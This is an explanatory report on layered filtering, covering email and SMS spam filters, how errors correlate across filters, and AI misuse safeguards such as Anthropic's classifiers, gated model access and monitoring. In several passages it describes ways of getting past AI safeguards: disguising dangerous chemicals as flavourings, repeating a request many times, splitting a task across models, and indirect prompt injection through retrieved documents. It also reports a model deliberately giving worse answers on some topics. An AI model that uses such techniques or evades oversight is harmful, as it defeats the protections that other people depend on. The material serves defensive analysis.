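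More recent figures compare layers. Microsoft began in July 2025 to publish what other companies' filters add to Defender, its own email security product. It updated the results in *Clarity in complexity* (December 2025), *From transparency to action* (March 2026) and *Microsoft Defender email security benchmarking* (June 2026). The filters in this comparison are add-ons that work behind Defender and move messages out of the inbox or between folders. On average, they increased the catch by these amounts:

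| Microsoft's report | Malicious email | Spam | Promotional and bulk email |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| July 2025 | 0.30% | 0.51% | 20% |
| December 2025 | 0.50% | 1.65% | 9.4% |
| March 2026 | 0.24% | 0.29% | 13.7% |
| June 2026 | 0.13% | 0.28% | 16.85% |

The July 2025 row is not fully comparable with the others because Microsoft later corrected for cases where both products got credit for an email Defender had blocked.

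Microsoft reports the add-ons' extra catch of malicious email as a percentage of everything Defender catches, whereas the added catch rate defined earlier is a percentage of what Defender misses. The add-ons can therefore seem to contribute almost nothing even if they catch most of what Defender misses. Suppose Defender catches a million malicious emails and misses 2,000. An add-on that finds 1,300 of those would have an added catch rate of 65% but appear as 0.13% in Microsoft's table. If Defender had missed 13,000 instead, the same 0.13% would mean an added catch rate of only 10%. The table doesn't give the number of misses, so we can't tell which rate is closer to the truth.

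The figures for removal after delivery have a similar problem, because they count only the malicious emails that Defender or an add-on recognised. Of the malicious emails removed from inboxes, Defender removed 45% in the December 2025 report, 70.8% in March 2026 and 96% in June 2026, and the add-ons removed the rest. Defender may have removed less than 96% of all the malicious emails that reached an inbox.

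Microsoft also compares Defender with gateways, the filters that some organisations place in front of their mailbox host. Between February and April 2026, Defender missed 59% fewer serious threats per 1,000 users than the best gateway. Misses per user depend on how many attacks users face as well as on the filter's catch rate. A gateway whose customers each face twice as many attacks as another's will miss twice as many per user, even if both catch the same share.

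Two competitors object to Microsoft's method. Proofpoint, which sells a gateway, points out that Microsoft never receives the emails a gateway stops, so its measurements can't include them. In *Prevention Before the Inbox*, Check Point complains that Microsoft gave it no credit for what it blocked before delivery. All three companies have products to sell, but the two competitors are right that each company sees only part of the filtering chain.

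### The rules for bulk senders

A host can safely reject unauthenticated mail only after legitimate senders authenticate theirs. Gmail and Yahoo have imposed rules on bulk senders since 2024, and Microsoft has enforced its own since May 2025, according to *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026* (Satish M, 2026). Google's *Email sender guidelines* require even small senders to set up SPF or DKIM and to keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.3%.

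Google credits its rules with a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users, or 265 billion fewer in 2024, as tech360.tv reported that October. It also found that 50% more bulk senders were following the best security practices. Some domain owners had acted early. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* counts 2.5 million domains that published new authentication or DMARC records in the first sixty days of 2024. (Valimail sells authentication services.)

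These figures measure authentication, not how much spam is stopped, and spammers can authenticate their mail too. Authentication helps indirectly: as more honest senders adopt it, a host can reject unauthenticated mail with fewer mistakes. The host can also give a domain a bad reputation with more confidence that the domain's owner is responsible.

The rules also give sending services a reason to monitor their customers. Mailgun, one such service, now alerts customers whose domains reach Google's 0.3% spam rate limit, according to *Mailgun Adds Alerts at Google's 0.3% Spam Rate Limit* (Touil, 2026).

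Governments can also require email authentication. In 2017, the United States ordered its civilian federal agencies to adopt all three standards and to set DMARC to reject mail that fails its checks. The agencies' use of DMARC rose from about 14% to more than 91% within eighteen months, according to *The Coverage Gap* (2026).

### Companies with and without an extra filter

Luo and colleagues compared organisations that had an extra filter in front of their mailbox host with organisations that did not. Their data came from thousands of Barracuda customers with Microsoft mailboxes and covered January 2020, October 2020 and January 2021. It contained more than 800,000 phishing emails and about 4 billion other emails, all of them delivered. Three quarters of the organisations used an extra filter.

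In January 2020, the organisations without an extra filter received 55,515 phishing emails. Of these, 41,474 (75%) came from internet addresses that also got phishing emails through to organisations with the filter. The researchers found a similar overlap of 73% in a sample of about the same size from the organisations with the filter.

The study doesn't give the extra filters' catch rate, because the data leave out whatever they blocked. Organisations with an extra filter made up 75% of the sample and received 75% of the phishing emails delivered that January. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the extra filter made little difference to how much phishing arrived. But they may have differed, since large organisations and frequent targets have more reason to buy an extra filter.

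Barracuda added a detector that tracks how much phishing and how much ordinary mail each network is currently sending. Over four and a half months, it found 3% to 5% more attacks than the company's existing detectors, which relied on the text and links in emails.

Some of the phishing emails may never have passed through the extra filter. Luo and colleagues classified an organisation as filtered if its public directory entry directed mail to an outside filtering service. An email sent straight to the mailbox host would bypass that service, but in their data it would look like one the service had missed.

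### When mail skips a filter

Email providers sometimes deliberately let mail skip a filter. Google announced that American political committees could avoid Gmail's usual spam filtering from 8 September 2026 if they verified their identity, met security requirements and kept their spam rate below 0.3% (Horne, 2026, *Gmail is making it harder to ignore political fundraising emails*).

More often the gap is an accident. Rao and colleagues studied 1,601 university and company domains that used one of 15 outside filtering services. They tested whether each domain's mailbox host would also accept mail from a machine that had nothing to do with the service. In 80% of the cases they could test (1,262 of 1,577), it would. The share was 88% for domains hosted by Gmail and 78% for those on Microsoft's Exchange Online. (The total differs from 1,601 because the researchers could not test some domains,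 while others used two hosts.)

The researchers checked the result by other means for 327 domains and found no errors. They may still have misjudged a few organisations that accept such mail and then discard it under their own rules. They counted the open routes but did not measure how many attackers used them. An email sent through an open route still has to get past the mailbox host's own filters.

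Even so, much more harmful mail can get through a good filter's defences if a small share of it skips the filter. If a filter catches a share *c* of the harmful mail it receives, and a share *s* of all harmful mail skips it, the filter stops *c* × (1 − *s*) of the total. With invented figures, a filter that catches 99% would stop 89.1% if a tenth of the harmful mail skipped it, and the share getting through would rise from 1% to 10.9%. If an attacker sends everything by a route that skips the filter, the filter stops none of it.

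This happens because the filtering service can't make the mailbox host refuse mail that hasn't come through the filter. The customer's administrator has to set that restriction, and usually knows less about email security than the staff of either company. Mail arrives normally without the restriction, so nothing alerts the administrator that it's missing.

Poor instructions explain part of the problem. Mimecast's guide for Gmail customers did not include a step to restrict incoming mail, and 95% of those customers were open to a bypass. Two other services gave instructions for Exchange Online that still allowed a bypass when an administrator followed them exactly. But 87% of Proofpoint's Gmail customers were also open to a bypass, even though its guide described the risk and named the right setting.

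Some administrators may leave the route open because they fear losing mail, which brings complaints straight away, while a bypass may go unnoticed for years. Gmail users had reported that the restriction could block or mislabel legitimate messages. Some domains also appeared to use Gmail as a backup in case the filtering service failed, which works only if Gmail accepts mail from anyone.

Rao and colleagues reported their findings to the 15 filtering services. Proofpoint, Forcepoint and HornetSecurity said they would notify or advise their customers. Mimecast and Broadcom said they would consider contacting theirs, and Cloudflare and AppRiver acknowledged the findings. Barracuda, Cisco, Sophos, Fortinet and N-able considered the problem out of scope because it arose from the customer's configuration, not a fault in their service. The other three did not reply.

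A mailbox host can do more by changing its defaults, since many administrators never alter them. In December 2026, Microsoft made a setting called Reject Direct Send generally available and switched it on for new Exchange Online customers, according to SMTPedia, the news site that Touil writes for. The setting refuses unauthenticated mail that uses the organisation's own domain as the sender. This stops a fraudster posing as a colleague from sending mail straight to the host, but one posing as a courier still can, unless the administrator has restricted the host to mail from the filtering service.

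## When do several weak filters make a strong one?

Several weak filters can make a strong one if they miss different items. Suppose three filters each miss 70% of scam texts, about the share that most of the carriers missed in the 2022 experiment, and that their misses are independent. The first filter lets 70% through. The second lets through 70% of those, or 49% of the total, and the third leaves 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). Together they stop 66% of the scams, although each filter alone stops only 30%. Stopping 99% would take thirteen such filters.

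Multiplying the filters' miss rates gives the residual rate only if the filters are independent, meaning that their misses are unrelated. Real filters tend to miss some of the same items, so the actual residual rate is higher than this product.

### Two filters that miss the same items

For two filters that check the same item, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula:

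**residual = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates, the share of harmful items each filter would let through on its own. The correlation between their misses is ρ (rho), which is zero if the misses are unrelated, positive if the filters tend to miss the same items, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Multiplying ρ by the square root converts it into a share of items. The square root is largest when both filters miss about half of the harmful items, and zero if either filter misses all or none of them, because that filter's results never vary.

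Suppose each filter misses 30%. The product is 0.09 and the square root is 0.21. With a correlation of 0.5, the share that gets past both filters is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 0.195, or 19.5%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Gets past both filters | Share of the first filter's misses that the second stops |
|---:|---:|---:|
| −0.43 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

A second filter helps less when it is correlated with the first, but it still helps if it catches anything the first one misses. At a correlation of 0.5, more than twice as much gets through as with independent filters, but the second filter still stops about a third of what the first one misses.

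The 2022 experiment allows a rough estimate of how strongly two real filters' misses are correlated. Of the 13 scam texts that T-Mobile let through, the bulk sender SimpleTexting missed six, Text-em-all missed seven, and both missed five. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about three. The correlation is 0.55, though 13 texts are too few to measure it precisely. A text normally passes through only one of these two companies, so they do not form a chain, but their filters evidently tend to miss the same texts.

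The formula does not extend to three filters. Suppose three filters each miss half of all scams, and any two of them are independent. The share of scams that gets past all three could still be anywhere from 0% to 25%. Because the correlations between pairs don't determine this share, somebody has to measure it by testing the whole chain.

### Why filters miss the same items

A second copy of a filter misses exactly what the first one missed. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) distinguishes redundancy, having several copies of a component, from diversity, making the components deliberately different.

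Software engineers hoped to avoid this by having separate teams write the same program. If two versions each failed once in a thousand uses and their failures were independent, both would fail only once in a million uses. In experiments, the versions' failures were strongly correlated, but the combined systems were still much more reliable on average than single versions.

Filters can fail together even if they were built independently, because some items are hard for any filter to catch. Littlewood and Strigini express the chance that two filters both miss the next attack as the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance. The covariance is positive if the two filters tend to miss the same attacks.

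In an invented case, 75% of scams are easy to spot and 25% are hard. Within each group, the filters miss scams independently of one another.

| | Easy scams | Hard scams | All scams |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Filter A misses | 10% | 90% | 30% |
| Filter B misses | 10% | 90% | 30% |
| Filter C misses | 40% | 10% | 32.5% |
| A and B both miss | 1% | 81% | 21% |
| A and C both miss | 4% | 9% | 5.25% |

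A and B together let through 21% of scams, compared with the 9% expected from their overall miss rates if their misses were independent. Adding a third filter like them would reduce that only to 18%, whereas three independent filters would let through less than 3%. Filter C is slightly worse than B on its own but works much better with A, because it catches the hard scams. A buyer who picked the two filters with the best overall scores would therefore choose A and B, and let through more scams than with A and C.

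Littlewood and Strigini use the term "tailored diversity" for choosing layers that are strong against whatever the others are likely to miss. A buyer doing this needs each filter's miss rate for each type of attack, not just its average. The better filter's miss rate for each type then gives a worst case, even if the buyer doesn't know how correlated the filters' misses are. Between A and C, the better filter for each type misses 10% of the easy scams and 10% of the hard ones, so at most 10% of all scams can get past both.

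Filters may also share information or parts. If several layers use the same blocklist, a link missing from it passes that check in every layer. MetroPCS, which shares T-Mobile's network, blocked six scam texts, and T-Mobile blocked the same six plus one more.

AI filters often have a common origin. Among the guard models listed in *ExpGuard* (2026), Llama Guard is a modified version of Meta's Llama 2, and Aegis-Guard is a modified version of Llama Guard. If a company uses both, they will probably miss many of the same things.

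Even AI models from different companies make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. The overlap was greater between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models, even if they came from different developers. Replacing two mediocre filters with two excellent ones may therefore reduce the number of misses but make the two filters' errors more correlated.

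These figures show whether two models make the same mistake once both are wrong, which is not the ρ in the formula. A hiring simulation in the same study is closer to a chain of filters. Each of 20 firms interviewed the top quarter of the applicants. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% would have been rejected by all 20. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got no interview anywhere. (Some firms would have picked the same model, which accounts for part of the difference.)

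One likely cause of correlated errors is that developers train their models on much of the same public text. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) proposes this explanation after finding correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Shared data may not explain all of the correlation, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. Questions, like scams, can also be hard for everyone, and in Alotaibi and Ahmed's tests of AI safeguards, the difficulty of the request explained much of the correlation.

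Filters are more likely to complement each other when they examine different evidence. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter at Anthropic that combines a classifier that reads the conversation with a probe, a small detector that reads the model's internal activity as it writes. The two appear to pick up different signs of harm, and together they can work better than either alone.

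An attacker can make the correlation worse by looking for weaknesses the filters share. In the invented example, a fraudster who sent only hard scams would get 81% of them past A and B, but no more than 9% past A and C. Lookalike letters had this effect on all three messaging apps tested in 2026.

Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's 13 root name servers, which direct computers to the right part of the address system. The servers are in different places, so a fire or flood is unlikely to disable more than one. But if all 13 ran software with the same flaw, an intruder who found it could break into every one with little extra effort. Protecting against this requires running different software on different servers.

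### What the 2022 counts imply for a whole SMS chain

We calculated the estimates here from counts by Timko and Rahman, who did not measure how many scam texts a complete chain would stop.

T-Mobile let through 13 of the 20 scam texts. Of those 13, SimpleTexting, the better bulk sender, would have missed six, and the app NomoRobo would have missed eight. If SimpleTexting's and NomoRobo's misses among those 13 were independent, the three filters together would let through about 18% of the texts (13/20 × 6/13 × 8/13), or between three and four.

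The headline counts are consistent with anywhere from 5% to 30% of the texts reaching the inbox. If the seven texts that SimpleTexting stopped and the five that NomoRobo stopped were all different, one of the 20 would get through. If NomoRobo's five were all among SimpleTexting's seven, six would get through.

Timko and Rahman also count the blocked texts by type of scam, which narrows the range. Two prize scams got past T-Mobile. SimpleTexting stopped one of them and NomoRobo stopped neither, so at least one would have been delivered. SimpleTexting missed the only text that was just a link, but NomoRobo stopped it. Across all the types, between two and five of the 20 texts would have been delivered (10% to 25%). That range is still too wide to show whether the two filters' misses are positively or negatively correlated. It also leaves out the uncertainty from such a small sample, and it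 assumes that each filter would behave the same way in the combined chain.

With Twilio, Verizon and an app that blocks nothing, all 20 scams would be delivered. Six of the ten apps may block nothing, though nobody tested them on the seven texts that T-Mobile had blocked.

Both chains have three layers, so the number of layers is a poor guide to how well a chain protects people. The same 20 scam texts could result in two to 20 deliveries, depending on which companies handle them.

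### False positives add up too

Ten independent filters that each wrongly stop 1% of harmless items would together stop 9.6% of them. A chain also stops everything that any one of its layers stops, so any chain that included Robokiller would have stopped all 20 harmless texts in the 2022 experiment.

Correlation between filters reduces the total number of harmless items wrongly stopped, because the filters tend to stop the same ones. A filter that differs from the others is more likely to catch harm they miss, but it may also stop harmless items they would let through.

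Combining AI safeguards can cause mistakes that none of them makes alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around a small language model, Vicuna-7B, with 100 harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones. With one safeguard at a time, the system refused between 8% and 39% of the prompts. Across all these single-safeguard tests, it refused 60% of the prompts at least once. With all seven safeguards running together, it refused 83%.

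No single safeguard had caused the system to refuse the extra 23 prompts. Two of the safeguards do more than block. One changes the model's instructions, and the other replaces the prompt with several altered copies and takes a vote. In combination they produced new refusals. Ordinary requests would probably be refused less often than these near-harmful ones, but the result shows that adding up false positives from separate tests can understate the total for a full stack.

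### Some layers can't see the harm

If a filter cannot detect an attack, its miss rate for that attack is 100%, whatever its average catch rate, so adding it does not lower the combined miss rate. For example, a carrier's filter cannot catch texts from an SMS blaster because it never receives them.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) illustrates this with invented catch rates for an AI assistant that reads company documents. In a direct prompt injection, a user tries to override the assistant's instructions. The model resists 60% of these attempts, a filter on the user's request stops 70%, and a filter on the answer stops 50%. Together they let through 6% (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5).

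In an indirect injection, the attacker hides instructions in a document that the assistant later retrieves. The request filter checks only what the user typed, so it barely reduces the share of attacks that get through, from 80% to 76%. The answer filter brings that down to 42%. The most effective layer is a separate model that reads untrusted documents but cannot act on them, which reduces the figure to about 4%. Only access controls on the documents stop a user from retrieving one he has no right to see.

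Two filters that each see half of an exchange can also do worse than one that sees all of it. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. Attackers got past the answer classifier by having the model refer to dangerous chemicals as food flavourings, so that the answer looked innocent when read without the request. Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request. Testers found 13 serious breaches in 695,000 attempts against the two classifiers and two in 226,000 against the single one, which is about half the rate. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the second figure rests on only two breaches. The single classifier also cost about 50% more to run.

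### Repeated attempts

So far each harmful item has had one chance to get through, but an attacker can often try again. If each of K independent attempts has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. With a 3% chance per attempt and 50 attempts, that is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78%.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* how much repetition can matter. They gave 50 harmful requests once each to Llama 2, a small model that Meta released in 2023, and it refused them all. They then repeated each request 100 times in the same words. The answers varied because the model chooses its words partly at random. For 25 of the 50 requests, another AI model judged at least one answer harmful. A cruder test that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successful jailbreaks, but some of those answers were incoherent or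 off topic.

The formula assumes the same chance of success on every attempt, so it doesn't cover an attacker who learns from failed attempts. It can also exaggerate the danger if requests differ in difficulty. Suppose the average chance is 3% because a tenth of requests succeed 30% of the time and the rest never do. After 50 attempts at each request, only 10% of requests would have succeeded, while the formula predicts 78%. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports a milder effect. The success rate on each request followed the formula, but the average over many requests generally rose more slowly because some were much harder than others.

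Limiting the number of attempts can therefore be as valuable as a better filter. If a company closes the attacker's account after five attempts, each with a 3% chance of success, the attacker's overall chance of success is 14% instead of 78%. The bulk senders' suspensions work this way, as long as the attacker can't easily open another account.

### What the order of the layers changes

If each layer only blocks or passes an item, and its decision doesn't depend on the layers before it, their order affects how much computing the filtering takes but not which items get through. Postfix's *POSTSCREEN_README*, part of the documentation for a widely used mail server, recommends putting the least demanding checks first. A single lightweight process screens incoming connections. More complex checks on the sending server follow, then a quick search for forbidden attachments and known viruses. Full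 content analysis comes last and handles only the mail that remains.

Many AI filters save money in a different way. A cheap classifier checks everything and passes only suspicious items to an expensive one, which makes the final decision. Whatever the cheap classifier considers safe goes straight through. Suppose the cheap filter flags 80% of harmful items and 10% of harmless ones, the expensive filter flags 99% and 1%, and their errors are independent:

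| Arrangement | Harmful items stopped | Harmless items stopped | Harmless items the expensive filter must check |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Either filter can block | 99.8% | 10.9% | 90% |
| The expensive filter checks only what the cheap one flags | 79.2% | 0.1% | 10% |

The second arrangement is cheaper and makes far fewer mistakes on harmless items, but it can never catch more than the cheap filter flags. *Escalate or Close (2026)* gives an example from detecting attacks on websites. One detector caught 99% of a type of attack when it examined all the traffic. When a simple text model chose which fifth of the traffic to pass on, the pair caught only 19%. The detector caught 79% when a better language model chose the traffic, and at least 97% when a set of rules did.

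Cunningham and colleagues therefore set their first classifier to flag the vast majority of known attacks, even though it also flagged a lot of harmless traffic. This classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it, so the pair used about 43% of the compute needed to run the second classifier on everything. A later version used the probe as its first stage and flagged only 0.05% of real traffic for refusal.

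The order of the layers can also affect what later ones can detect. When an outside filtering service forwards an email, the mailbox host sees the service's connecting address instead of the original sender's, so it can't use that address to check the sender's reputation. Similarly, when an AI safeguard rewrites a prompt, the next safeguard checks the rewritten text instead of the original. Alotaibi and Ahmed warn that a result for one order of safeguards doesn't carry over to another.

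## Who moderates AI outputs today, and what can each party see?

Anthropic, an American AI company, sells its most capable public model under two names. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.2, but only organisations that Anthropic has approved can use Claude Mythos 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the underlying model is the same, and Fable's safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology make a general release possible. Mythos can therefore answer some requests that Fable does not answer.

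A model provider has five main ways to limit misuse:

- It can leave dangerous material out of the training data.
- It can train the model to refuse harmful requests.
- It can run classifiers on prompts and responses.
- It can monitor accounts for patterns of misuse.
- It can restrict who uses the model.

Anthropic uses the last four for Fable. Moonshot, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, used the first for Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The platform, the deployer and the distribution channel can add their own filters, and each has information that the provider lacks.

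### When a provider's filter flags a request

Anthropic introduced Fable's classifiers with an earlier version, Fable 5, in June 2026. They covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using one model's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered it instead. Anthropic said it would inform users whenever this happened. The classifiers ran by default, and customers who wanted weaker ones had to apply.

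Passing a request from Fable to Opus protects against misuse of abilities that Fable has and Opus lacks. Opus has its own safeguards, but an attacker still gets an answer if those safeguards allow one. Some safeguards don't pass the request to another model. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Fable 5 also gave deliberately worse answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI.

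Ordinary fraud is not among the three areas. If the fraudster asks Fable for a message about an unpaid parcel fee, he must still get past the model's trained refusals and any other safeguards, but a real courier might ask for the same message in the same words.

Requests about computer security are ambiguous in the same way, because defenders and attackers both look for flaws in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company's classifiers block ambiguous requests as well as clearly harmful ones. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model and accepted that this would frustrate users.

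Early data showed that Opus took over in fewer than 5% of Fable sessions. This isn't a false positive rate, because some of those sessions may have involved real misuse and a session can contain many requests. If the classifiers wrongly flagged 0.25% of harmless requests at random, about 5% of sessions with 20 requests would contain at least one flag. The rate also differed widely between users, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus. Biologists would have run into the filter on most of their biology requests, while novelists would rarely have seen it.

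Anthropic has not given a single catch rate for the whole system. It reports that outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made progress towards one in a brief test. Another outside tester sent single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. This is strong evidence that the system stops attackers who copy a trick from the internet, but weaker evidence that it stops those who spread a task over many innocent-looking requests.

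### A bypass and its repair

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government imposed export controls that required the company to block foreign nationals from using it. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make the model identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

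Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Because the classifier was trained to recognise that technique, the figure is weak evidence of how well it would block new ones. The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

The bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic gave the exploit task to eight other models, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same demonstration. By Anthropic's account, the researchers had got into the safety margin without reaching the more dangerous abilities behind it. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, also judged both the old and the new safeguards to be extraordinarily strong.

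Amazon is also one of the companies that host Claude. A platform can evidently find a hole in a provider's filter, but in this case only the provider could retrain the classifier. Anthropic is now drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how far it takes the attacker beyond tools he already has
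- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how much effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily someone else could find it

With a shared scale, a platform that finds a bypass could tell the provider how urgent it is. Mobile operators, by contrast, seem to each write their own filtering rules.

### Monitoring over time

A classifier that reads one conversation can miss an attack spread over several. For models at least as capable as Fable 5, Anthropic therefore requires 30-day retention of all traffic, including traffic through other companies' platforms. The records also help it find false positives. Anthropic says that it won't train new models on this data, that it logs every time a person looks at it, and that it deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases.

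This rule was a change for Anthropic's business customers. How much a provider can see depends on its contracts as well as the technology. A deployer with confidential data may therefore prefer a provider that keeps less data.

Repeated attempts at a refused request are an ambiguous sign of misuse. Rescorla points out that AI systems sometimes refuse innocent requests, which gives honest users a reason to try again. A monitoring system that suspended everyone who reworded a refused prompt would catch some attackers, but also many people whose requests were wrongly refused.

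### Weaker filters for approved customers

A security company that tests its clients' networks needs many of the answers that Fable's classifiers block. It can apply for Mythos 5.2 through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and biomedical researchers can apply through a similar programme for the life sciences. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the two versions differ only in their safeguards, which are more permissive in Mythos, mainly for biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic charges the same for both, $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text).

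Anthropic has used this split since June. It initially gave Mythos 5, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It planned to give selected biology researchers a version of Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cybersecurity ones. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 became generally available in September, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners. Security teams can now also apply for advanced cyber capabilities on two of Anthropic's cheaper models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

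The application gives Anthropic information that a prompt lacks. The words "find a way into this server" don't show whether the user has the owner's permission, but a vetted company can explain what it does and for whom. Lifting the filters only for such customers reduces false positives for the people they would harm most, without weakening the filters for everyone else.

This relies on the identity check for much of the protection the classifier would otherwise provide. Scammers already get around identity checks at bulk senders. Someone who hijacked an approved customer's Mythos account would face fewer filters than an ordinary Fable user, though Anthropic could still notice the change in how the account was used.

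Providers can also withhold a model from the public. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. According to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), the aim is for safety and security measures to keep pace with development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which he argues that whether someone can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them.

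The pause suggests that Anthropic does not expect its present filters to be good enough for its next models. It applies only to new releases, so Fable 5.2 remains on sale. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect model weights and improve the model's alignment. Weight security also matters for filtering, because a thief who copied the weights could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers.

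### Platforms and deployers

A platform can apply one set of filters to models from many providers. Microsoft, Amazon and Google set different defaults in 2025. Microsoft's service for OpenAI's models checked prompts and responses for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and blocked anything it rated medium severity or worse. Customers could make these filters stricter or more lenient, but needed Microsoft's approval to turn them off. Amazon's Bedrock service applied its configurable filters only if the customer set them up. Google left the adjustable filters for its newer Gemini models off by default in its programming interface, but always blocked certain material, such as content that endangers children.

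When Microsoft's filter blocked a prompt, it returned an error to the deployer's software. The deployer then decided what to show the user, such as an explanation or just a request to try again. A user may therefore not know which company blocked the prompt, much as a bulk sender's customer can't tell whether the carrier blocked a text.

Deployers know much more about the setting. A bank whose assistant answers customers' questions about their accounts can limit it to banking and reject everything else. That filter could block a request for malware without having to recognise malware, though it would be useless for a general chatbot. The bank also knows which customer has logged in, what they have asked before and whether they have just changed their address.

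The deployer's view matters most when the AI system can act. In a typical agent, as Rescorla describes it, software called an agent wrapper sends the model the user's request and a list of tools, such as one for checking a calendar or sending an email. To use a tool, the model returns a specially structured response that names it. The wrapper runs the tool and sends the result back to the model, often without notifying the user. This repeats until the model can give a final answer.

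Whoever runs the wrapper can inspect each action before carrying it out. They could let the agent draft emails freely but ask a person to approve any message to more than ten recipients. Human review is too slow for every answer, so it makes most sense for rare actions that are hard to undo. The model provider sees the request to use the tool, but may not know whether the recipients are colleagues or strangers.

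The quality of filtering varies between deployers. A two-person company can build a product on the same model as a bank and add only a system prompt. It may also lack the staff to investigate a suspicious user, and it sees only its own users' requests. If a fraudster tries the same trick on twenty small products, each company sees only one odd request.

### Distribution channels

Once the parcel message leaves the assistant, email hosts and carriers judge it like any other message, by its sender, links, wording and volume. Whether an AI model wrote it hardly matters, since a scam does the same harm either way.

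Channel operators also see how recipients react, through spam complaints and 7726 reports that the company that ran the model may never receive. That company might have handled a request for one polite delivery notice, while the bulk-sending service sees the notice go to ten thousand people who have never ordered anything.

Some harmful outputs never pass through such a channel. If the fraudster obtains code that breaks into the courier's computers, he can run it from his own machine, where no mailbox host or carrier can inspect it. The only remaining defence is then whatever security the courier has. Advice that a person reads and follows may not pass through any later filter.

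### What each party can see

These are typical cases, and one company may fill several of the roles:

| Party | Usually sees | Usually does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts and answers from many customers; the same jailbreak appearing in several places | Who the user is; whether he has permission; what he does with the answer |
| Platform | The deployer's identity and payments; traffic to several providers' models | The deployer's own users; how the product presents the answer |
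| Deployer | The user's account and history; the purpose of the product; the tools the AI system uses | The same user's activity in other products |
| Distribution channel | The sender's account; the number of recipients; complaints | The prompt; how the sender produced the message |

When someone asks an AI system to find the flaws in a login page, the provider sees a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. If the deployer is a company whose engineers use the assistant on its own software, it can check whether it owns the page. But if twenty accounts at different deployers submit the same page within an hour, only the provider or the platform can notice.

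If an attacker splits a task between rival models, neither the provider nor the deployer can connect the parts. The attacker could ask Claude for one part and Gemini for another, and each company would see only half of the task. A platform that hosts several models might see both halves if the attacker used the same account for both and the platform's contracts allow it to inspect the requests.

The parties can fill some of these gaps by sharing information. Anthropic learns customers' purposes through its verification programmes and receives traffic from other companies' platforms under its retention rule. Each transfer reduces privacy, because the provider learns more about people who have done nothing wrong.

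### When anyone can download the model

Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3.1 Pro in two steps. It made the model available through its apps and API in late October 2026 and promised the full weights by 4 November, according to Kimi's launch post. Until a company publishes a model's weights, it can change the filters or close an account whenever it finds misuse. After that, it can do so only on its own service, not for copies that others run.

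| Safeguard | On Moonshot's own service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of training data | Remains | Remains, but further training may restore the ability |
| Trained refusals | Remain | Remain until the user removes them |
| Classifiers | Moonshot can run them | Only if whoever runs the copy adds them |
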